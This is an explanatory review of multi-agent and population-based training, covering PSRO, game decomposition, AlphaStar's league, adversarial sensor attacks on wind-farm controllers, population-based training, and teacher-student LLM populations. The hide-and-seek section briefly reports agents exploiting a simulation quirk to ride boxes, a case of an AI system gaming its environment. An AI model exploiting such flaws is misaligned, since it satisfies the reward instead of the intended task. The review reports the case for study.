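For two rounds, PSRO behaves just like naive self-play. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy game is to play only paper. But rock is still in the pool when scissors is added, so the next equilibrium solves the game exactly, which fictitious play never does in a finite number of these rounds. Stopping PSRO one round earlier would have left an all-paper mixture, which scissors beats every time. The payoff table would not have shown this weakness, because paper beats or draws with everything in the pool at that point.

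Both methods take a lot of computation in large games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that each round requires solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem. There may be a great many rounds, and in 2024 Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved exponential lower bounds for double oracle in zero-sum games. The payoff table also grows with the square of the pool's size, so 900 policies have more than 400,000 pairings.

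### Splitting a game into a ranking and a ring

A pool is unnecessary if every new agent that beats the latest one also beats all its predecessors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a way to separate the part of a game that works like this from the part that does not. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus one half. A game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating f such that

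φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

It is *cyclic* if every agent's φ averages zero over all opponents, so that wins against some always come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. For a finite set of agents, each agent's rating is its mean φ against the whole set, itself included. The differences between ratings give the transitive part, and subtracting them from φ leaves the cyclic part.

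Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. Their ratings are then 0.05 for A, 0 for B and −0.05 for C.

| Pairing | φ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| B against C | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| A against C | −0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |

A has the highest rating and C the lowest, yet C usually beats A. A procedure that always replaces the current agent with one that beats it would go from C to B to A and back to C. In a game with a large cyclic part, the ratings also depend partly on which agents are in the set. If a second copy of C joins, B overtakes A, because B does well against C and A does badly.

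In a purely transitive game, training against any fixed opponent leads to the same best policy. Real ratings are usually closer to the Elo model used in chess, where the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. The ranking is still consistent, but the learner soon gains little from playing a weak fixed opponent. The learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the learner's chance of winning. This product falls from 0.25 in an even match to about 0.01 when the learner wins 99% of the time. Self-play suits such games because it keeps the matches close.

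Self-play fails in the *disc game*, the standard example of a cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v's payoff against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent at the centre would draw with everyone. But an agent that takes gradient steps against its current copy moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so it spirals outward, as the players in the xy game do when they update simultaneously.

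Balduzzi and colleagues also tested which opponents from a pool are worth training against. They proposed a variant of PSRO called *rectified Nash response*, in which each agent in the equilibrium mixture trains only against the opponents it already beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock to stop losing to paper makes it more like scissors. Doing the same to all three strategies makes them more alike, whereas training each to win more decisively against the strategy it already beats keeps them distinct. One of the games they used was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each spread 10 coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game.

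With the same number of best-response computations, the rectified version produced the strongest pools in both Blotto and a second allocation game. Responding to the equilibrium mixture and responding to the plain average did about equally well, and self-play came last. However, self-play produces a single agent, which cannot mix strategies as a pool can. When Balduzzi and colleagues scored all of self-play's past agents as a pool, that pool slightly outperformed those from the equilibrium and average methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game. So in Blotto, most of the apparent advantage of those two methods came from having many agents at the end rather than from training against them.

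### Spinning tops and the size of the pool

If a pool works by covering the rings in a game, it has to be large enough to cover them. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of styles at that level of skill that beat one another in rings. The shape is narrow at the top because the strongest players have few good alternatives, and narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in between.

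The argument for large pools is simplest if strategies fall into layers, where every strategy beats all those in lower layers and cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, occur only within a layer. Suppose the pool already contains every strategy in one layer, and a new strategy may join only if it beats every current member. The new strategy cannot come from that layer, because it would have to beat itself, and it cannot come from a lower layer, because it would lose to the strategies in that layer. It must therefore come from a higher layer.

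A smaller pool carries no such guarantee. Add dynamite to rock-paper-scissors, a fourth move that beats the other three. A learner that only has to beat the last opponent can go round the ring forever without trying dynamite, but once the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, dynamite is the only move that beats them all. (Any two of the three would also do, so covering the whole layer is sufficient but not always necessary.)

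Real games do not have such tidy layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use *Nash clusters* instead. They find the equilibrium mixture over all strategies, put the strategies it uses into the top cluster, remove them and repeat with the rest. If a pool contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the pool belongs to a higher cluster.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that one such ring in Go contains at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though nobody would play them. Each strategy has an identification number. An agent using the strategy encodes this number in its early moves, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, looks up in a fixed table which of them should win, and plays to bring that result about. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such numbers before one player can no longer win or lose. These strategies are weak, so they sit in the bulge, and no feasible pool could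 cover the bulge of Go. Where training starts therefore matters, because an agent that begins by imitating good players, or uses search to choose its moves, starts nearer the top and has fewer styles to cover.

They tested the idea by sampling about 1,000 agents for each of several board games. Most of these agents used search programs of varying depth with different random seeds, and some deliberately tried to lose. Using the table of results between these agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a pool with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled through the same agents. Larger ones improved more before they began to cycle, and those above a critical size reached the best agent in almost every game. No pool size helped in the disc game, while a pool of one was enough in a game that followed the Elo model.

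The sample is tiny compared with the more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies for tic-tac-toe alone. The choice of agents may also have contributed to the shape, because searching deeply and trying to lose both leave little room for variety. Nobody can calculate the width of a large game without exploring all of it, so researchers can use the theory to explain why a pool may need to be large, but not to calculate how large it should be for a real project.

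### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is difficult to train for because the game is large and its strategies form cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Players build an economy and an army in real time, see only part of the map, and choose one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which began by imitating recorded human games. Twelve learners then trained in parallel for 44 days. From time to time, each added a frozen copy of itself to a shared pool called the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

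| Learner | Number | Opponents | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | all stored players, favouring those that beat it, plus current main agents | never |
| Main exploiters | 3, one per race | current main agents only | periodically |
| League exploiters | 6, two per race | all stored players, favouring those that beat it | periodically |

Exploiters learn to win, as the main agents do, but they face different opponents. They are not rewarded for helping the main agents, though DeepMind (2019) compares them to a friend who helps someone practise by exposing their flaws. A main exploiter plays only the current main agents, so it can specialise in a trick that most other players would easily stop. Its frozen copies join the league, and the main agents play against them until they can handle the trick. League exploiters look for weaknesses that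 the whole league shares. Resetting both kinds of exploiter leads them to try new strategies, which can remain fragile because no main exploiter targets them.

The main agents and league exploiters choose stored opponents by *prioritised fictitious self-play*. If w(B) is the rate at which opponent B beats the learner, then

probability of playing B = w(B) / sum of w(C) over all stored opponents C

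Suppose one player in a league of 900 beats the learner half the time, and each of the other 899 beats it 2% of the time. Ordinary fictitious play, which samples opponents uniformly, would give the strongest player 0.11% of the games. Weighting each player by its win rate against the learner gives the strongest player 0.5/(0.5 + 17.98), or 2.7%, about 24 times as many. Squaring the win rates first would raise its share to 41%, so the choice of weighting matters a lot when most of the league is easy to beat.

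Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and only main agents. The last column below gives the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, as a measure of forgetting.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
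| Latest version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half prioritised past | 1540 | 71% |

The agent trained equally against all past versions was the weakest by far. Judging by its rating, it would score only about 10% against the agent from naive self-play, perhaps because it spent most of its games on obsolete opponents. Adding the prioritised pool to self-play raised the agent's rating by only 21 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 53% against the agent from self-play alone, but it raised the worst result against a past version from 46% to 71%. In this test, nearly all of the agent's strength came from training against the latest opponent, and the pool prevented forgetting.

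Exploiters contributed much more to strength. The second measure rates the whole league by letting each side pick the best mixture of its own players.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to scoring about 84% against the main agents trained alone. Some of the gain may come from additional computation, since exploiters are learners too, and in the full run each of the twelve learners had its own 32 processors. The league also depended on its starting point. Without any human data, the agent reached only 149 Elo, compared with 936 for imitation alone.

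On the public game server, the finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The agents played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them over repeated games, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the result does not directly measure exploitability. Within the league, they found that the equilibrium mixture put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests steady progress instead of circling. But a pool can reveal only rings made up entirely of its own members, as the all-paper mixture showed. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave each exploiter a specific goal and report that this made the exploiters much better at finding flaws in the main agent and the league.

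### A zoo of adversaries in a wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments that compare different opponent schedules on one practical task. In the simulation, one turbine stands behind another and loses power in its wake. A controller can turn the turbines slightly out of the wind to steer the wake aside. The controller's reward is the farm's power relative to leaving the turbines facing the wind. An adversary falsifies the sensor readings within fixed limits, such as 10 degrees of wind direction and 4 metres per second of wind speed. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, so the game is zero-sum.

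The experiments used three training schedules. In "Arms Race", the controller and adversary take turns training, each against only the latest version of the other. In "Synthetic Self Play", the controller trains against a pool of all past adversaries and random sensor noise, drawn with equal probability. In "Self-Play", both learn at the same time, but they have separate networks, so this is co-evolution despite the name.

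The Arms Race produced the best controller on the main measure, although the theory of pools would favour the zoo. Quick and colleagues took the strongest controller and adversary from each schedule and played them against one another. The Arms Race controller's worst result was a 7.9% gain in power, while the other controllers' worst results were losses of 32% and 39%. The second of these had been trained only on random noise. In one attack on it, the adversary made the rear turbine appear to produce no power, and the controller responded with turns so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine.

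Other measures favour other schedules. For nearly the whole run, the zoo produced the best controllers under accurate sensors and under random noise, although its controllers lost their skill with accurate sensors after the eighth round. Simultaneous learning produced the adversaries that did the most damage to a conventional controller built on a wake model. The Arms Race controllers also lost skills during training. The sixth could no longer cope with random noise, and the ninth could no longer cope with accurate readings. The winning controller was the seventh, so keeping the last one instead would have given a different result.

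The zoo may have performed poorly because training was divided among too many opponents. Each round had 250,000 training steps, so with ten opponents in the zoo, each gets about 25,000. AlphaStar's agents also did worst when they played all past versions equally. But the wind-farm evidence is too thin to settle this. Quick and colleagues evaluated the controllers in only five wind conditions and warn that different random seeds in training "will almost certainly yield different results". The schedules also collected data differently, with six parallel simulations for the Arms Race and the zoo but only one for simultaneous learning. In addition, the conventional controller cannot fall below the baseline, because its design limits the effect of false readings. The Arms Race controller's worst case is only about 8 percentage points better than that safe alternative, compared with 47 points better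 than the noise-trained controller.

### Pools against regularised policy gradients

A learner with the right regularisation may not need a pool of opponents at all. Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy gradients could match or outperform specialised methods, including neural versions of fictitious play and double oracle. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured exploitability in toy games, such as a small version of poker with 936 decision situations, or had relied on head-to-head matches, which can mislead when strategies beat each other in a ring. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five larger games, with about 6 million to 27 million decision situations each. One is liar's dice, and the other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of the connection game Hex on a 3-by-3 board, in which players cannot see each other's pieces.

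They compared seven algorithms. Two were pool methods, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and PSRO. They also included ESCHER, which uses regret minimisation, and the regularised Nash dynamics behind DeepNash. The other three were general-purpose policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a variant of PPO. PPO limits the size of each policy update. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times with fresh seeds. In total, the 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each took over 345,000 processor hours.

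The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally. NFSP and regularised Nash dynamics matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did badly in three of the hidden-board games and only occasionally found an equilibrium in the fourth, a version of Hex in which the first player can always win without randomising. On a scale where 1 means that a best-responding opponent wins every game, 90% of PSRO's settings had an exploitability of at least 0.79 in phantom tic-tac-toe and at least 0.75 in "abrupt" dark Hex, where a player who bumps into a hidden piece loses the turn. Magnetic mirror descent reached roughly 0.14 and 0.20 in the same two games, but this was in a separate check that used settings already known to work.

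Rudolph and colleagues trained each of PSRO's best responses for 20 times as many games, in case too little training had left them too weak, but the results got worse. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the score that only the best 10% of settings beat rose from 0.79 to 0.88, where lower is better. The results may have worsened because longer rounds meant fewer of them within the fixed budget of steps.

Fictitious play is slow in these games even with perfect best responses. When Rudolph and colleagues ran it in exact form, without neural networks, its exploitability after 512 rounds was still 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.19 in abrupt dark Hex. A modern form of regret minimisation had reached less than 0.002 in both. Pool methods are therefore weak here partly because of the schedule itself, not just the learner that supplies the best responses.

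All three winning methods reward randomness, so the results do not vindicate naive self-play. Performance depended heavily on the size of that reward, called the entropy coefficient. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Earlier researchers who found that PPO failed in these games may have been testing it with almost no regularisation. Some theory also supports policy gradients. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that one such method approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training comes close to the equilibrium, which is weaker than a guarantee about the last policy.

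Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved that policy gradients do at least as well as the pool methods in general. Because they tuned the pool methods while expecting them to lose, they published every run and released the software for the designers of rival methods to use. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving beyond 10 million steps.

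The comparison is also harder to interpret because the experiment changed the learning algorithm along with the choice of opponents. NFSP and PSRO both trained their best responses with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, while the winners used policy gradients. A fairer test of the pool alone would train PSRO's best responses with regularised PPO.

AlphaStar comes closer to that combination. Its learners used policy gradients and were penalized for straying from the imitation policy. This penalty raised the rating from 1020 to 1400 in the smaller setting. The main agents that reached 1540 already had the penalty, and exploiters still added 284 points. A pool may help more in StarCraft than in hidden tic-tac-toe. A competent air attack takes thousands of coordinated actions, so a learner that mostly plays ground units will rarely find one by acting a little more randomly,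 but an exploiter can devote its whole training to one.

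## Population-based training: copying the better learners

*Population-based training* determines which learners continue. People often confuse it with an opponent pool, which determines whom a learner plays, because both involve many agents. A project can use either without the other. AlphaStar's twelve learners shared a league of opponents, but none took over a more successful learner's weights. Forty programs could each practise alone in a maze while the training system overwrites the worst with copies of the best.

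Agents in a population can also change one another's task by learning. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents to produce, trade and eat fruit in a simulated market, each for its own reward. Once local prices emerged, some agents learned to carry goods from regions where they were cheap to regions where they were expensive. The researchers write that such a population could in theory explore forever, but in practice it often reaches an equilibrium and stops exploring. Population-based training adds selection to this learning.

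### Four learners and two settings

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its *hyperparameters* are settings that control the training itself, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) or the entropy bonus. A bad setting can ruin a run, and the best value often changes as the run goes on. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, tune these settings during training:

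1. Several learners start with different weights and settings and train in parallel.
2. At intervals, each learner's score is compared with the scores of others.
3. A learner that is doing badly discards its weights and settings and copies those of a better one.
4. It changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and resumes training.

The rule for copying varies. In one version, a learner in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In another, each learner compares itself with one random rival and copies it only if the rival's last ten scores are significantly better.

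The table below shows an example with four learners and invented scores. It uses a simpler rule, in which the worst learner copies the best after every check. Each cell gives the learning rate, the entropy bonus and the score.

| Learner | First check | Second check | Third check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010, 0.010: **62** | 0.0010, 0.010: **70** | 0.0010, 0.010: **75** |
| B | 0.0003, 0.010: **48** | 0.0003, 0.010: **60** | 0.0003, 0.010: **71** |
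| C | 0.0010, 0.001: **41** | 0.0010, 0.001: **52** | 0.00096, 0.0064: **82** |
| D | 0.0030, 0.001: **15** | 0.0012, 0.008: **74** | 0.0012, 0.008: **78** |

D's learning rate is too high, so after the first check it copies A, raises the rate by a fifth and lowers the bonus by a fifth. After the second check, C copies D and lowers both settings. The weights that score 82 at the end have therefore trained at learning rates of 0.0010, 0.0012 and then 0.00096, a schedule that nobody chose in advance. After the third check, B copies C, and all four learners then descend from A.

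Copying the weights matters as much as copying the settings, because the copying learner inherits the progress the other has already made. Jaderberg and colleagues give the example of two learners trying to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9. One can reduce only a and the other only b, so each gets stuck at a value of about 0.4. If the weaker one copies the other's position every four steps and slightly alters its own direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2.

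### Selection on a fixed task

Population-based training on a single-agent task is selection without co-evolution. The learners affect which of them survive but not what the survivors have to learn, so removing B from the table would not change A's score.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with the same number of learners using random settings and no copying. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, copying raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games the average rose from 147% to 181%. They also tried copying only the settings or only the weights on four of the 3D tasks, with 20 learners:

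| Task | No copying | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Laser tag | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with a random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Copying both weights and settings beat no copying on every task, while copying only one sometimes did much worse. Changing the settings during training also mattered, since agents that used the population's final settings from the start did not do as well.

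The same paper applied the method to generative adversarial networks, where co-evolution happens within pairs of networks and selection happens between pairs. Each of the 45 population members was a generator and a discriminator training against each other. Networks from different pairs never trained against each other. A fixed image classifier scored each pair's output, and a pair that copied another took both of its networks. The best score on the standard measure of image quality rose from 6.45 to 6.89, and training was stable. Selection on an outside measure can thus stabilize two co-evolving networks, because a pair whose training becomes unstable scores badly and is replaced.

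### Capture the flag

Selection becomes part of co-evolution when a learner's fitness is its win rate against other members of the population. The best-known example is in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), which describes agents trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. In each five-minute game, two teams of two compete to carry the enemy flag to their own base more often. Players can "tag" opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, and the maps varied from game to game.

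Thirty agents learned in parallel, each for about 450,000 games. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then three others of similar skill, and assigned the four to teams at random. If P is the chance that the first agent beats another, the system chose that other agent with a probability proportional to

exp(−(P − ½)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6

An agent that the first agent would beat 90% of the time was therefore about 18 times less likely to join the game than an evenly matched one. This keeps matches close, as self-play does, whereas AlphaStar's weighting favours the opponents that win most. Teammates came from the same draw.

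It is hard to tell from a single win or loss which of 4,500 actions helped, so the agents learned in two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning maximised an internal reward, which gave a weight to each of 13 events such as picking up a flag or tagging its carrier. In the outer loop, population-based training selected for winning. The system periodically compared two agents by estimating how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and settings. The threshold in the paper is 70%, which apparently means the stronger team's chance of winning. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, and the new copy played 1,000 games before it could change again.

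Winning is zero-sum between the teams, but the inner rewards don't have to be. Under Quake's standard scoring, a capture earns 6 points for the player who makes it, 5 for the teammate and none for the opponents. Agents trained on these points would together earn more from a game with ten captures on each side than from a game with none. The evolved rewards moved away from this scoring. Early in training, they put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled, and the agents defended their base more.

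Agents trained through self-play with a reward only for winning learned nothing. Those rewarded with Quake's standard points levelled off below strong human players, while agents trained with the full method became much better than those players. One set of figures compares the intermediate versions. These agents had not trained on "fetch", a game without opponents in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can.

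| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard points | 9 |
| Population with selection, standard points | 14 |
| The same, with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Evolving the rewards improved performance more than moving from self-play to a population did. Moving to a population gave the agents varied partners and also started them copying one another, so the experiment does not show how much the copying itself contributed. Fetch measures navigation and teamwork rather than skill against opponents.

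Forty people with experience of such games then played in mixed tournaments, without knowing which players were agents. Two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two humans. A human beat two agents only when paired with an agent, in 5% of games. The agents reacted in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

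In a separate test for weaknesses, two professional games testers played repeatedly against a fixed pair of agents. On one complex map that stayed the same, they were winning consistently after six hours. They had charted the agents' usual routes and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. On maps that changed every game, they won only 25% of the time after twelve hours of practice. The map kept changing during the agents' training, so their rivals in the population had little to gain from learning a trick that worked on only one map.

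### How copying uses up diversity

Selection helps learners recover from bad settings and unlucky starts, but each copy overwrites another learner. Copying never starts a new line of descent, so the number of surviving lines can never rise. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an Atari run and an image-generation run from their 2017 experiments, and in each run all the final agents descended from a single initial agent.

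The population would end up descended from a single learner even if copying had nothing to do with skill. Suppose each copy overwrites a random learner with another random learner in a population of N. If we trace the final learners back in time, each copy joins two of the k remaining lines of descent with probability k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)). Adding up the expected waiting times shows that it takes (N − 1)² copies on average until one family is left, which is 9 copies for four learners and 841 for thirty, or about 28 per learner. Selection usually speeds this up, and in the four-learner example it took only three copies. Relatives can still diverge as they train, but whatever the other founders had learned is lost.

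Copying works worst in small populations. With ten learners, it scored below random search in two of the four Atari games, though by less than the spread between runs. With 80 learners, it beat random search in all four games, scoring 9,001 points to 6,506 in Ms. Pac-Man, for example. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 learners were enough for consistent gains.

When fitness is the win rate, selection also favours whatever beats the present population. Suppose ten rock-paper-scissors players have fixed moves, with six playing rock, one paper and three scissors. Against a random member, paper earns 0.3 points per game, rock 0.2 and scissors −0.5. After each round, the three worst players copy the best. The three scissors players switch to paper first, and all the rock players follow over the next two rounds. The population's exploitability has then risen from 0.3 to 1, because scissors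 would win every game, but scissors disappeared in the first round, when it was the worst choice. The average score was zero throughout, so it did not reveal the rise in exploitability. Learners that keep experimenting could rediscover scissors, but a complicated tactic may take far longer to find again.

The simplest way to preserve variety is to use a larger population. Another is to draw new settings from the original range instead of adjusting the copied ones, though this restores variety in the settings but not in the weights. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) addresses a different effect of greedy selection. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once but slows later progress, so selection on current scores tends to lower it too early, whereas good hand-made schedules often keep it high for much of the run. As its name suggests, the method takes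 into account how fast a learner is improving. The capture-the-flag team listed maintaining diversity and greedy selection among its unsolved problems.

### Language models scored on one another

Some recent work applies selection to language models whose fitness depends on their rivals. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) studies a population of agents that differ in their prompts and configurations, with no changes to weights. Each generation adds a few children made by merging existing strategies, then removes the same number of agents, and low-ranked agents are more likely to be removed. An agent's fitness is its average score against the current population, so its rank can change even when its prompt does not.

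Other systems train the weights as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites one as a structural answer to the collapse of self-play. In that system, co-evolving groups evaluate each other, which replaces a model's own estimate of how hard its problems are. The description fits *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), in which four teachers write programming problems and four students solve them. All eight are LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen model with 7 billion parameters.

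At each step, the system pairs every teacher with a student of similar rating. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers. A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The teacher earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but it earns 0 if all of them fail and −1 if the problem is invalid.

When all the answers are properly formatted, the student's average reward is 1.5s − 0.5. If at least one attempt succeeds, 1.5 times the teacher's reward plus the student's average reward equals 1. Rescaling one side's rewards does not change its choices, so in these cases the teacher and student have exactly opposed interests. The exception for unsolved problems makes the full game general-sum and removes the teacher's incentive to set impossible problems.

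Every ten steps, children of higher-rated teachers and students replace the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student. A child is either a copy of one parent with some random changes or a mixture that takes each layer from one of two parents. In tests, children took 10 to 20 steps to recover their parents' performance, so some may still be recovering at the next ranking. The 200-step run allows about 20 replacements on each side. In a population of four, it would take an average of nine random copies for all members to descend from the same original, although children with two parents can preserve parts of both.

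The baseline was a single adapter that both wrote and solved problems. Its problems became steadily simpler until it solved nearly all of them, whereas the population's problems grew more complex and the lead switched between teachers and students. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on separate tests. The population's scores are averages over all eight adapters.

| Test | Single adapter | Population average |
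|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| MATH-500 | 59.4 | 69.8 |
| Average of the mathematics tests | 34.1 | 38.2 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that the population did better on every mathematics test, but their figures do not quite support this. They give separate scores for five of the seven tests. If the averages cover all seven, the population must have scored nearly four points lower in total on the other two, AIME 2025 and GSM8K.

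The comparison also gave each adapter the same amount of training, so the population used about eight times as much in total. Because the adapters shared the base model, the running time was only 1.31 times the baseline's. One teacher and one student, with no other adapters to copy, beat the single adapter on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles is the main cause of the improvement. Their main experiments do not include eight adapters trained without replacing the weaker ones, so they do not show whether copying the better learners contributed to the improvement.

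## What an adapting opponent adds, and how progress stalls

Training rivals alongside an agent takes a lot of computation, so it is worthwhile only if rivals that keep learning produce something that fixed ones do not. The best-known argument for them comes from a game of hide-and-seek.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers move among random walls and rooms, where they can grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders earn 1 if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite, except that any agent that strays too far from the play area receives a penalty of 10. Nobody earns anything during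 the first 40% of a game, because the seekers cannot move while the hiders prepare.

No agent earns anything for touching an object, yet the agents learned to use the boxes and ramps in stages:

| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
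| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area before they build |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. Agents can ride a box only because a quirk in the simulation lets them push themselves along without touching the ground.

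Each strategy in the table counters the one before it. If the seekers never learned to do more than chase, a shelter would always work, and the hiders would have no reason to lock a ramp. This is a good argument for training against opponents that learn, but the experiment did not test it, because no run kept one team frozen. Baker and colleagues compared their agents with ones rewarded instead for reaching unfamiliar states. Those agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, and much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe.

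In the reported runs, all the agents shared one set of network weights, so the training was self-play. Agents with separate weights also reached all six stages but needed more games. Runs that processed 16,000 or fewer chunks of experience per update never reached the fourth stage, and runs with less variation in the layout reached fewer stages.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the hide-and-seek agents had learned anything more widely useful by retraining them on five new tasks in the same world. They compared the results with those of agents previously trained to explore and agents starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at tracking how many boxes had gone behind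 a wall. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the agents starting from scratch, despite having built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but not the skills themselves.

### Random, frozen and learning opponents

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. Four defenders move sideways along one end of a ten-lane board, and an attacker sends units down the lanes towards them. The attacker chooses each unit's lane, health, speed and other traits, and uses more energy to send stronger units. The rewards are nearly zero-sum. Hill trained both sides together for 500 games, then trained each side separately against an opponent that acted at random, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The table gives the share of games in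 which each tactic appeared.

| Tactic | Both sides random | Trained against a random opponent | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker sends units down both edges at once | 10% | 14% | 94% |
| Attacker sends one unit directly behind another | 7% | 21% | 98% |
| Defenders spread over different lanes | 1% | 13% | 93% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 1% | 9% | 81% |

Hill concludes that mutual adaptation produces the tactics. But a random opponent is unskilled as well as fixed, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Training against a skilled opponent that had stopped learning might have produced the same tactics.

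The attacker's figures also depend on how long the games last. Games lasted 83 steps on average when both sides trained together, but only 14 when the attacker faced random defenders. The co-trained attacker used its two tactics about 25 times as often per game, but only about four times as often per step. The defenders' result does not have this problem because their games against a random attacker lasted 216 steps, which gave them more time to show the tactics. Hill also counted tactics but did not measure strength or play the co-trained defenders against the others.

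A number of other papers include the control that Hill's experiment lacks, and Zong and colleagues pooled these papers in their survey. They included only papers that tested the same model in the same setting with both a frozen counterpart and an evolving one. If a paper had several baselines, they chose the one that differed from the full method mainly in whether the counterpart could evolve. They then averaged the differences within each paper. Performance improved in most settings when the counterpart evolved, but the gains shrank as training went on.

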